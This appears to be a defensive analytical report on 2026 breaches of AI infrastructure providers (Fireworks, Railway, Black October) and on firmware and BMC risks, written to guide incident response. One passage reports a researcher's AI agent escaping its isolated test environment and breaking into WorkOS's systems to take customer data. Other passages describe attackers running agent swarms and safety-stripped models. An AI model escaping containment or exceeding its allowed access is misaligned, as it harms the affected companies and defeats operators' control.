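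Notion, one of those other customers, used Fireworks to sort queries for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI, and to run open-weight models inside its product. Fireworks alerted it on the evening of 2 November. Developers at first believed the breach affected only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Notion still disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted all the files it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have taken real customer records, and on 8 November the parties finalised the list of leaked data, which included transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI.

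According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor's monitoring detected unusual activity in its own systems, and the company revoked the key it had issued to Fireworks, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. By then the intruders had a credential that let them publish extensions in Cursor's marketplace, and on 29 October they used it to distribute the altered Claude Code extension.

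Cursor's public account also grew over time. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor's 30 October notice described the extension, the hours it was available and the number of people who might have received it. In a 13 November update, Cursor traced the chain back to the key at Fireworks.

| Customer | How it learned | When it cut the connection | When it confirmed the loss | What the intruders took |
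|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Fireworks told it on 9 October | Immediately | 13 October | Drivers' personal data, including licence details |
| Notion | Fireworks told it on 2 November | 3 November | 8 November | AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor | Its own monitoring | Before 29 October, by TecnoAndroid's account | Published in full on 13 November | Coding-session records, credentials, and then support and business data |

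All three customers cut off Fireworks after learning of the breach. Uber did so 25 days before Notion because Fireworks told it that much earlier. The intruders had Notion's transcripts for about four weeks before Notion could respond if they took them in the first breach, or for nine days if they took them on 24 October. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a route through the cloud provider, while the outlet's other article quotes Fireworks' description of the stolen internal credentials. The date of the warning fits the cloud provider route better.

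### What suspending a supplier can still prevent

Cutting off a supplier after a theft does not recover what was stolen. Meta could not get back the training methods that Mercor lost. Notion deleted its files at Fireworks, but the intruders had already copied some of them. A sceptic could go further and argue that cutting off the supplier achieves nothing, and that the customer loses a useful service only to appear to have acted.

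Cursor's experience also supports the sceptic. Revoking the Fireworks key closed the original route, but the intruders no longer needed it because they had already found the marketplace credential in data from Cursor's internal systems. Cursor therefore had to respond to a breach of its own systems. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt the marketplace and redeployed its production infrastructure as a precaution. Cursor blocked the last malicious activity on 1 November.

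But the argument assumes that the theft is over, and at Fireworks it was not. Intruders returned by a different route 18 days after Fireworks detected the first breach. LiteLLM also had another malicious release in October, according to Head Topics' *October Cyberattacks Highlight Supply Chain Risks in Cloud and AI Infrastructure*, a news aggregator's summary. By 24 October Uber had not sent Fireworks anything through those connections for about two weeks, so the intruders who came through the cloud provider could not find recent Uber data that had arrived that way. Older files could still be in Fireworks's storage, because closing a connection does not delete what was already sent. Notion's response was more complete because it deleted its files as well as disconnecting, and Uber would have gained more from deletion on 9 October than Notion did on 3 November.

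Losses from stolen credentials also build up over time. Wiz, a cloud security company, traced two cases from the October attacks in which thieves tested stolen keys within 30 minutes but did not use them heavily until four and seven days later, Infobae reports. An owner who cancelled a key on the second or third day would have avoided nearly all of the charges. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a day, Greig notes, and reach $1m at some organisations before anyone revoked access.

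A customer can get most of the benefit of a full suspension while still using the service if it replaces every credential the supplier held, removes its old files and sends nothing sensitive for a few weeks. Full suspension adds protection mainly when the customer cannot separate sensitive material from the rest. Mercor's customers may have been in that position, since most of what they exchanged with it was secret.

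The customer's users need a warning as well. Notion's transcripts kept whatever users had typed, including any passwords or keys they pasted into a chat. Deleting a transcript does not cancel the keys in it, and only the users could do that. Notion began notifying them on 9 November. If the intruders copied the transcripts on 24 October, that was 16 days later, much longer than the thieves in Wiz's two cases waited. Notion needed until 8 November to establish which records had been taken, but a general warning on 3 November would have done little harm, since users who had never pasted in a key could have ignored it.

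Cursor could have reduced the harm more easily before the breach than after it. Most of the copied session records dated from 2025, and Network Security Magazine reports that some contained unredacted credentials. If Cursor had removed the credentials, or deleted the records when they were no longer useful, the stolen key would have exposed much less. Limiting the key to read-only access did help, because the intruders could not use it to alter the data that Cursor and Fireworks exchanged in their shared storage area.

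### How easily the customer can replace the supplier

OpenAI kept working with Mercor in April 2026, but five months earlier it had dropped another supplier, Mixpanel, after a breach. Mixpanel's software measured how visitors used the website for OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models. Attackers deceived Mixpanel staff with a text message and copied customer data. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the discovery to 8 November 2025, while ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* gives 9 November. The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no passwords or payment details. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, examined the affected data, then stopped using the company and began a wider review of its suppliers.

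The data was less sensitive than the material at Mercor, but OpenAI responded more severely, probably because it could more easily do without the analytics supplier. A website keeps working when its owner removes an analytics tool, and many companies sell similar ones. If K is close to zero, even a small chance of further harm is enough to justify ending the contract. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two decisions, so this explanation is an inference, and other differences, such as how well each supplier cooperated, may also have mattered.

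Notion's situation was closer to the Mixpanel case. Many hosts can run an open-weight model, because its weights are public. Notion lost its Insights feature during the investigation, but customers could still use the rest of the product. Cursor likewise moved its inference traffic, the requests that models answer for its users, away from Fireworks. Leaving is harder for a company with a half-trained model on a supplier's machines. It has to move the checkpoint, the training data and the training software, and first check that the intruder left nothing behind in any of them.

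A lab that leaves a data vendor must give the replacement the same instructions, which exposes its methods to another company with its own staff and open-source packages. If the new vendor also depends on LiteLLM or similar software, the move does little to reduce the risk. The lab should at least ask what software the new vendor runs before sending it anything.

### How far to rely on the supplier's account

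On 25 November 2025, Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen dataset, and OpenAI then began to notify the users whose information it contained, SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI could read the file itself instead of interpreting a phrase like "limited customer data". It still had to correct its public description of the breach. On 19 December, OpenAI added to *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had submitted help requests. It had already notified them with everyone else.

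Fireworks and Cursor also expanded their public accounts as they investigated, and neither company's later statements narrowed what it had described earlier. Three breaches are too few to establish a pattern, and companies may have less reason to publicise a correction that makes an incident look smaller. The first account is still likely to be incomplete, because investigators find the evidence of access piece by piece and the company usually publishes before they finish. A customer should therefore assume that at least as much happened as the first statement describes.

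A customer can also investigate from its own side, since it knows, or should know, which files it sent to the supplier and which keys it issued. Uber needed only four days after the warning to establish that the hackers had accessed its drivers' data. Cursor's own monitoring gave it information that was not in any bulletin from Fireworks. A company with no record of what it shared must either trust the supplier or assume that the intruder has everything, and it may not have time in the week after a breach to find out which assumption is right.

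Some customers of a breached supplier know more than others, and they rarely share it. Uber confirmed its loss on 13 October, but Notion stayed connected to Fireworks for another three weeks. The two companies had no obvious reason to be in contact, and Uber may have had legal or commercial reasons to stay quiet while it investigated. Only Fireworks was in a position to know what had happened to all of its customers. When negotiating a contract, a developer could ask its supplier to tell it if another customer confirms a loss, without naming that customer. Notion would then have learned in October that data had left Fireworks, which was not in the public bulletin.

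## Judging how far a compromise extends

Fireworks' customers depended on its account of the breach, and Fireworks could describe only what its investigators had found. Investigators at any breached company, whether a supplier or an AI developer, have to establish when the intruder entered, which credentials it could read, which machines it reached, and which of its actions the logs would have missed. The answers determine how much work has to stop. A developer that wants to move its work to another provider of computing, storage or model hosting also has to check whether the same intruder has reached that provider or whether the provider has the same weakness.

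### Setting the bounds inside one company

Investigators usually start from an alert and work backwards. They identify the account or machine behind the suspicious activity, look for how the intruder gained control of it, and repeat this until they reach the point of entry. An AI developer needs the date of entry to decide which checkpoints the intruder could have altered. That date is only as reliable as the records behind it. If a company keeps its logs for 30 days and the oldest suspicious record is 29 days old, the intruder may have arrived earlier, and investigators can give only the latest possible date of entry.

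Investigators then list every credential the intruder could have read on the machines it controlled, and treat each one as stolen even if nobody has misused it. Each credential opens other systems, which may hold more credentials, so they repeat the search until it adds nothing new to the list.

A single missed credential can leave attackers with access even after all the others have been replaced. When the TanStack package attack of May 2026 reached Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, the company believed it had replaced every credential involved, according to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. It had missed a token, which the attackers used to get into its code repositories. The Stack's *How GitHub and Grafana were hit by supply chain attacks* reports that Grafana took nearly a week to realise that the attackers were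 holding its source code for ransom.

Encryption shortens the list of what may be compromised only if the intruder could not also get the means to decrypt the data. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, suffered a breach in April 2026 through an outside AI tool. According to the security company Trend Micro, Vercel had not encrypted stored credentials that its system classed as non-sensitive, so an intruder with internal access could read them.

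Investigators can judge how far an intruder got from the servers a stolen credential could open and from the servers where login records show it was used. These two counts can differ greatly in a training cluster. A developer with 100,000 GPUs, at eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If an intruder held an administrator's key that works on all of them, and the logs show it was used on three, the intruder reached between three and 12,500 servers. Investigators can rule out a server only when they have reliable records of what happened on it.

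Sometimes the records needed to judge how far a breach extends do not exist. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers. After hackers breached it in October 2026, the company did not know which customers they had reached or whether they had taken any data, according to The Blaze's *Another major AI attack hits the internet* (2026). Its systems do not track what customers store, so customers had to look for signs of tampering themselves.

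### What "no evidence of access" means

A report that investigators found no evidence of access, like Fireworks' first bulletin, doesn't show how thoroughly they searched. They have evidence that no access occurred only if their records would have captured it.

Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that an intruder reached the system where a developer stores its weights. They search the logs and find nothing. If the logs would reveal 95% of such intrusions, the chance that one occurred and they missed it is 1.5%, compared with a 70% chance that none occurred, so the probability of access falls to about 2%. If the logs would reveal only 20% of them, the probability falls to about 26%.

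In the earlier example, with $500m of harm at stake, a ten-day stop was worth its cost if the probability was above 20%. A developer should therefore still stop after the poor search but carry on after the good one, although both found nothing.

Grafana's later statement was more useful because it specified where investigators had looked. The company let Mandiant, Google's incident response business, query its logs from 1 June. Mandiant reported "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories behind what users receive. Grafana's users can tell from this that the finding does not cover private internal code, but they cannot tell how much the logs would have missed.

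An assurance that data went no further can also depend on the intruder's word. A security researcher's AI agent escaped an isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which sells login tools to software companies. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), the researcher confirmed deleting the stolen customer data without sharing it further. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the agent's requests. The researcher may well be telling the truth, but WorkOS's logs cannot show what happened to the data after it left the company's systems.

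### Railway's 26 hours

Railway runs other companies' applications, and its customers store passwords and keys on the platform as environment variables. Staff there first underestimated how far a compromise extended and had to widen their estimate the next morning. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 06:50 | The intruder starts probing the servers that build customers' software |
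| 07:28 | The intruder exploits an unknown flaw, reads files on a shared server and takes a credential |
| 13:58 | An alert about unusual requests reaches the engineer on call |
| 17:03 | Railway halts all builds |
| 17:28 | Railway replaces the stolen credential and limits what build servers can reach; it later reopens builds |
| 21 October, 07:22 | Railway halts builds again |
| 09:24 | Railway completes the eviction |
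| 20:19 | Railway cancels every user's session and token |
| 20:44 | Railway publishes its first warning |
| 22 October, 22:49 | Railway has restored builds for customers on every plan |

The intrusion lasted about 26 hours, from the first exploit to the eviction. The intruder tried many routes at once while Railway worked in parallel to close them, which Cooper and colleagues describe as a "contest of agent speed". Railway believes the intruder used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but it did not publish its evidence, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

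The engineers traced the alert to the stolen credential, and then to the build in which the intruder had escaped. They had replaced the credential within three and a half hours of the alert. After they reopened builds, the intruder tried to escape from a build again and failed.

Railway did not know that the intruder had a copy of its source code. The stolen credential should have allowed the intruder only to complete builds, but an internal task-scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. The intruder used that system to read the stored histories of 353 builds, including one for Railway's own support site. The credential also gave access to saved copies of the code behind builds. In the source code, the intruder found a misconfigured identity setting in Railway's deployment pipeline, which led to a machine that held a credential for decrypting customers' variables.

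Investigators have to list what an intruder has learned as well as what it can still access. Replacing the build credential did not undo the exposure of the source code. An AI developer has similar material, such as the scripts that set up its training cluster, which a thief could keep studying after losing access.

Railway later used its build logs to reconstruct the requests made with the stolen credential. The records that would have revealed the copying probably existed on the evening of 20 October, though nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have taken to read them. A longer halt to customers' builds might not have prevented the theft either, because the intruder's second route ran through the deployment pipeline, which Railway would also have needed to pause or check.

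The second halt lasted more than 39 hours, about 37 of them after the eviction, while Railway hardened its systems. The halt also made it harder for customers to replace their stored keys. Cooper (2026) told all users in *Security Disclosure*, Railway's first warning, to replace every stored key immediately, but also that they could not release new versions of their software until builds resumed. A customer whose application needed a new release to pick up a new key may have had to choose between leaving the old key working and breaking the application. Railway later explained that changes submitted during the pause had not gone live and that customers would have to deploy them again.

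### A ceiling in place of a count

According to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026), Railway said in its preliminary report of 22 October that the intruder had decrypted variables belonging to at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Investigators could not identify at that point which stored values the intruder had recovered. Railway had better records for linked-account tokens and could count 1,852 users whose tokens the intruder had taken.

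The actual number of victims may be much lower than the maximum. Database logs recorded queries that selected variables with names matching AI providers' keys, and the intruder favoured customers with many variables. A customer that stored only a database password was therefore a less likely target, but Railway could not rule out that such a customer was affected.

The ceiling was still 1.85% in the full report on 10 November, but Fireworks' account had widened a month after its first bulletin, because the bulletin described what investigators had found so far. If a company reports what it cannot yet rule out, later findings will usually reduce the figure, provided the company knows all the intruder's routes. On the evening of 20 October, Railway would have calculated a ceiling far too low.

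On 17 October, the day after its breach, OpenCode, a maker of AI coding software, announced that the attack had affected 1.4% of its console's users and that anyone who had not received an email was unaffected. Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces* (2026) reproduces the post. The announcement spared nearly all users some work, but relying on it was safe only if OpenCode had found every affected user. As of 20 October the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), so outsiders could not judge whether it had.

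Railway estimates that thieves ran up $740,000 of charges on stolen AI keys, an average of $7.40 for each of the 100,000 workspaces. For many small customers, an hour spent following its advice that everyone replace their keys probably cost more than that, especially since Railway promised to cover losses that AI companies would not refund. But the charges would presumably have been higher if fewer people had replaced their keys. The average is also a poor guide for an AI developer, because a single forgotten key might open the storage that holds its checkpoints. Railway could not see what thieves did with keys on other companies' systems, and it published guides that helped customers search their own Amazon and Google cloud accounts for unusual access.

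### The wave called "Black October"

Cooper's warning on 21 October described the attack as part of a series aimed at platform companies. Nine days later, Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such platforms that had disclosed incidents that month: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. Read and McCarthy write for Wiz, which Google owns. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* reported that commentators were already using the name "Black October" for the month's attacks in general.

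By 3 November, Wiz had added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack to the list. Kernel.sh and Blacksmith brought the total to 14 by 7 November. Infobae also mentions an unconfirmed report about RunPod. Later in November, iTnews put the total at 15.

Judging by what each company sells, five of the 14 rent out GPUs or host training. RunPod also rents out GPUs.

| Platform | What it offers | Date on Wiz's list | What the company or press reported |
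|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Runs models and trains them for customers | 6 October | Stolen internal credentials |
| Andromeda | GPU clusters | 9 October | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Lightning AI | GPUs and training software | 15 October | Stolen credentials |
| Northflank | Application hosting, including GPUs | 30 October | Customers should assume that all their stored variables were exposed |
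| Brev | Access to GPU machines | 4–20 October | Possible exposure of keys to customers' machines |

Brev's incident is potentially the most serious for somebody training a model, because a key to the machine gives access to whatever the machine is running. The other nine platforms host applications, run background jobs or make tools for programmers. They matter to an AI developer mainly because its staff may have left keys there that open more important systems.

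The attackers consistently sought environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of a swarm of AI agents. Read and McCarthy attribute much of this to a market in stolen access. Thieves use the keys to run models at the owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking, or sell them to brokers. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed distillation, querying a commercial model at scale to train a copy.

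Wiz traced the two stolen keys described earlier, which thieves tested within 30 minutes, to the same breached platform. Each test was a single request, part of a one-minute sweep through keys belonging to several organisations. Both keys then received between 14 and 120 requests a day. Requests to one key came about a minute apart from requests to the other, which suggests that one automated job was checking that both still worked. Heavy use followed, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours on one key and 1.7 million in 13 hours on the other.

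### Whether one group was responsible

Wiz found no vulnerability or dependency common to the breaches, and not enough evidence to attribute them all to one group. The companies also gave different explanations for the intrusions. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, Railway blamed a flaw in its build servers, Warp blamed an outside vendor, and OpenCode blamed a "legacy system". Two keys were tested together, but both came from the same breach, so they do not link the platforms.

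Similar methods are weak evidence of a single attacker because anyone could obtain the same tools. ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to carry out security tests, appeared in July 2026. Help Net Security reports that more than 12,000 copies of the code existed by the time its author withdrew it in October. Its users included criminals seeking money, at least two groups that investigators link to China, and the researcher whose agent reached WorkOS. Railway's attacker used something similar, according to Wiz.

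The number of breaches also doesn't require a single attacker. If 200 comparable platforms each had a 2% chance of a breach in a month, four breaches would be expected, and nine or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If better tools doubled each platform's chance to 4%, nine or more would occur about 40% of the time. The figure of 200 is a guess, but the doubling is plausible. Most of the 16 security and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

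Still, Wiz's finding is also only a "no evidence" finding. Most of the companies were still investigating when Read and McCarthy wrote, and Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack had not shared technical details that would allow a comparison. Fireworks has since linked a breach of its systems to a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking, iTnews reports, but that does not tie the group to the other platforms. A developer planning in November 2026 could not assume either that the breaches were connected or that they were separate.

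### Causes that providers can share

Breaches at two providers can be connected in several ways, and some are much easier to check than others.

A shared dependency is a component or supplier that several providers rely on, so one breach can reach them all. Open-source packages are the most common example. The TanStack attack reached both OpenAI and Grafana, and an earlier attack in the same campaign had affected Lightning AI. Read and McCarthy mention the earlier attack but do not claim it led to Lightning's October breach. A provider can usually find out within hours whether it installed a bad version by searching its installation records, as Mercor and other users of LiteLLM had to do.

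A cloud host can be a shared dependency too. Fireworks' second breach came through an outside cloud provider, whose other customers also had reason to worry. A developer that rents from two companies may not know that both keep their machines in the same data centre unless it asks. A flaw in one make of server can likewise expose providers that have no business with each other.

One stolen credential can also give an attacker access to many organisations. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, broke into ConnectWise's cloud backup service and attempted to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. When this happens, the company that issued the credential can list the systems that accept it and warn their owners.

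Breaches are hardest to connect when one attacker repeats a method against providers that have made similar mistakes. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a study in which researchers did this. They uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of the software containers that separated customers, and reached other customers' confidential material at all three. They reported the weaknesses, and the providers fixed them. A search for a common package or host would not have connected these breaches, because the three companies shared a design. Other providers could have checked for the same weakness only if somebody had described the method to them.

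### The chance that a second provider is breached

When one provider reports a breach, the probability that another has been breached depends on how likely it is that they share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a shared cause, that such a cause would hit each provider half the time, and that otherwise each provider has a 2% chance of a breach. The probability for the second provider is then

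0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164, or 16.4%.

This is about eight times the background rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible shared cause.

If the second provider turns out to have been breached, the chance of a shared cause rises to 0.15 / 0.164, or 91%, and the chance that a third provider was breached rises to 46%. If investigators instead find good evidence that the second provider is clean, those chances fall to 18% and 11%. Silence from the second provider is weaker evidence that it is clean. If half of all breached providers would have discovered and announced the breach by now, silence lowers the chance that it was breached only from 16.4% to about 9%.

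A shared cause probably hits fewer than the assumed half of all providers when it is an attacker rather than a component. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that one group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or less than 5%, though other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Replacing 50% with 5% lowers the second provider's chance of a breach to 2.9%. A rate well above half would make more sense for a package that every provider installs automatically or a host that they all rent from.

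### Moving the work or stopping it

The calculation matters most to a developer whose current provider has confirmed a breach. The developer can pause training for ten days, which cost $122m in the earlier example, or move the training run elsewhere. Suppose moving costs $40m, mostly from a three-day delay, and a compromise at the new provider would cost $622m ($500m in harm plus $122m to redo work).

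| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that the new provider is breached | Expected cost of moving | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | $52m | $122m |
| 10% | 6.8% | $82m | $122m |
| 30% | 16.4% | $142m | $122m |
| 100% | 50% | $351m | $122m |

At 16.4% the developer should stop, but below about 13%, which corresponds to a 23% chance of a shared cause, it should move. The margin is small enough that the answers to a few questions could reverse the decision. If a day's inquiry could settle whether the two providers share a cause, the developer would stop in the 30% of cases where they do and move in the rest, at an average cost of $73m. That saves about $49m, while a day's delay costs $12m. The developer should therefore wait for the new provider's answers about its packages, hosts and recent alerts, even while thousands of GPUs stand idle.

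Like any customer leaving a breached supplier, the developer may carry the intruder's alterations with it, a risk the table leaves out. It also has to issue new credentials and copy its weights in a hurry, when mistakes are likely. Another provider may not have 100,000 GPUs to spare. Moving only some of the work, such as evaluations that need few machines, avoids the need for that many GPUs and exposes less.

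Moving to another system doesn't help if it has the same weakness. On 21 October governments in Europe took websites offline after researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. Mint reports that the flaws could have allowed attackers to take over as many as 70% of the world's websites. The US National Security Agency and FBI advised companies that could not fix the flaws immediately to shut their sites down. Owners of ordinary websites could not escape the problem by changing hosts, because the new host would run the same language, so they had to install the fix or take their sites offline.

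### Warnings between providers

A provider's discovery of a breach helps others most in the first few hours, when they can still search for the same intruder or cancel stolen keys. In October, Railway asked AI companies to cancel all the keys its customers had stored with it, which protected even customers who never read its notice. OpenCode warned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 30 October, Wiz alerted Northflank, which told its customers to assume that every variable they had stored was exposed. Northflank later confirmed that some customers had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys.

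Outsiders can sometimes notice a breach before the victim does. If a sweep tests keys from many organisations that all use one platform, the thief probably got the keys from that platform. Banks find hacked shops in a similar way, by looking for a shop where all the holders of stolen cards have paid. AI companies are well placed to do this because they see the stolen keys when thieves use them.

Warnings were still slow compared with the attacks. Microsoft described an intrusion in which an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. Railway's public warning came almost 31 hours after its first alert and 11 hours after the eviction. If thieves moved as fast as they did in Wiz's two cases, the warning came too late to stop them from testing keys but early enough to prevent most of the heavy misuse.

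Part of the delay is justified, because an announcement during the contest would alert the intruder and early accounts can be wrong. Neither reason rules out privately warning other providers' security teams, which can be useful even when the sender is unsure. Suppose ten providers each spend $50,000 searching their logs after a warning, each has a 16.4% chance of harbouring the intruder, and each early discovery saves $10m. The searches cost $0.5m in total and save about $16m on average, provided they find the intruder wherever it is present.

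The recipients need something to search for, such as the network addresses the intruder used, the accounts it created, or the hours when it was active. Few of October's victims had published such details by the end of the month, and Read and McCarthy complained that hardly anyone was connecting the incidents. Railway's full report, the most useful one for hosts with a similar design, appeared almost three weeks after the eviction. Other customers of the vendor that Warp blamed could check their exposure only if they knew which vendor it was.

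Investigators were also in short supply. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many hacked companies as it had between January and June, its chief executive told Reuters. Wiz reported a threefold increase in requests to investigate suspected breaches, and Palo Alto Networks, whose team was working for Fireworks, described an acute shortage of capacity across the industry. A provider that cannot hire investigators will take longer to learn what happened and to warn others. Steven Adair, president of the security company Volexity, told Mint that he expected a massive number of disclosures in the following weeks and months. A developer choosing a new provider that autumn therefore had reason to ask for the results of a recent search for intrusions, since a provider that had announced no breach might still have had one.

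## Suspected tampering with chips, firmware and server management

A provider searching for intruders normally checks its accounts, its network and its servers' operating systems. An intruder can also hide below the operating system, in the firmware, which is the code each device loads when it starts, or in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board that operators use to run the server remotely.

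### Why reinstalling the server is not enough

After a software breach, responders can wipe a server and reinstall it from a trusted copy. This does not change the server's management controller, because it has its own processor and software. A compromise there can survive even replacing the disk, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. Security tools that run in the operating system cannot monitor the controller. Operators usually check a controller's firmware by querying the controller itself, and altered firmware could falsely report that it is the latest official version.

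Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) mentions iLOBleed, malware that hides in the firmware of a server management controller made by HPE. Earlier research tied it to destructive attacks on servers.

The problem is worse for developers that rent servers, because an intruder may have altered the firmware before the lease began. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes how the firmware security company showed in 2019 that an attacker could plant altered controller firmware on a cloud server dedicated to one customer, and that the alteration would still be there for the next customer. If the firmware was altered before the training run, the developer may have no checkpoint from those machines that it can show to be clean. The developer usually cannot examine the controllers itself, because the provider runs them.

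### The MegaRAC flaw

The best-documented recent case involves MegaRAC, management software that AMI sells to server makers. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable controller over the network skip the login and take full control of it. The attacker could then run the server remotely, install malware, alter firmware, damage parts with excess voltage or force the server to reboot endlessly.

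Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10 when a controller is exposed to the internet. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 exposed controllers that might be vulnerable. It discovered the flaw while following up an earlier one that AMI had fixed in the same software, and could not determine whether the new flaw came from an incomplete fix or a separate change.

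SecurityWeek listed HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as makers whose servers were confirmed vulnerable. Gigabyte published its own notice, and Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploited, CISA warns* added the storage company NetApp. Fixes reached customers in stages because AMI had to supply the fix to each maker, each maker had to build it into its own firmware, and operators then had to take servers offline to install it.

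| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI releases its fix | 0 |
| 20 March | HPE publishes its bulletin | 9 |
| 17 April | Lenovo's fixes are available | 37 |
| 25 April | Gigabyte publishes a list of fixed versions | 45 |
| 25 June | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal agencies to act | 127 |

The first three dates come from Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), and the fourth from GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, it knew of no attacks that used it. About three months later, CISA (2025) had evidence of such attacks, and some fixes were still incomplete. The flaw was the first in a management controller to be added to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The listing confirms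 that attackers used the flaw, but not that they used it against an AI developer.

NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records the instruction to federal agencies to apply the maker's fix, or to stop using the product if no fix was available. An AI developer could hardly have followed the second part. If a developer with Gigabyte servers had stopped all work until Gigabyte published its notice, it would have waited 45 days. At $12.2m a day, as in the earlier example, the stop would have cost $549m, more than the $500m of harm it was meant to prevent. Developers in that position need a way to reduce the danger while they wait.

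### Exposed controllers at GPU providers in 2026

In July 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, reported 36,872 server management controllers reachable from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 exposed password hashes before login, and over 30% of the hashed passwords were weak enough for an outsider to recover. GPU providers were among the owners, and some of their servers still had factory-issued passwords, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

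Lava tested two servers at a US company that rents out GPUs and permits such tests. It recovered both passwords, stopped there and reported the problem the same day. The provider then closed the exposure. The researchers also found a ransom note on the login page of another company's controller. Nobody has confirmed the note's claim that the server's data was encrypted, but whoever wrote it must have got into the controller.

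In August HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors, most of them without a fix. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that some of the affected controllers manage a million dollars of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password. Before Moore's research, an intruder on a typical internal network could enter about 12% of the controllers without cracking a password, and afterwards about a third. Because only researchers' knowledge of the machines had changed, a provider whose controllers passed a careful check in July could have failed the same check in August.

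Counts of exposed controllers vary with the method. Network World gives about 51,000 that respond to one older management protocol, while TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives 86,000, which presumably includes other interfaces. Neither figure measures break-ins. Express Computer reports that Lava's researchers said attempts against exposed controllers were already under way, but the coverage identifies no AI training cluster that an intruder took over this way.

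A provider that finds one of its controllers exposed cannot easily rule out a break-in. An attacker who works out the password elsewhere makes no failed login attempts, so their absence from the log does not show that nobody got in. The Hacker News reports a warning from Lava that one exposed controller can put several customers' work at risk if they share infrastructure. The developer should ask the provider how long the controller was exposed and whether it could reach the controllers of the developer's own servers.

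### Nvidia's H20 and the alleged backdoor

Some hardware suspicions begin with an accusation without a technical finding. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for sale in China within US export limits. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator claimed the chip's built-in tracking and remote shutdown technology made it a backdoor risk. The regulator told Nvidia to explain and submit documents.

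Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would allow remote access or control, CTV News reported. The company repeated the denial in a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposed proposals to require remote shutdown controls in chips. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese and urged US policymakers to drop the idea of hardware tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

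The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), refers to allegations about Nvidia's chips and to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. This is weak evidence about the H20, because lawmakers would have had little reason to demand the functions if they believed the chips already had them.

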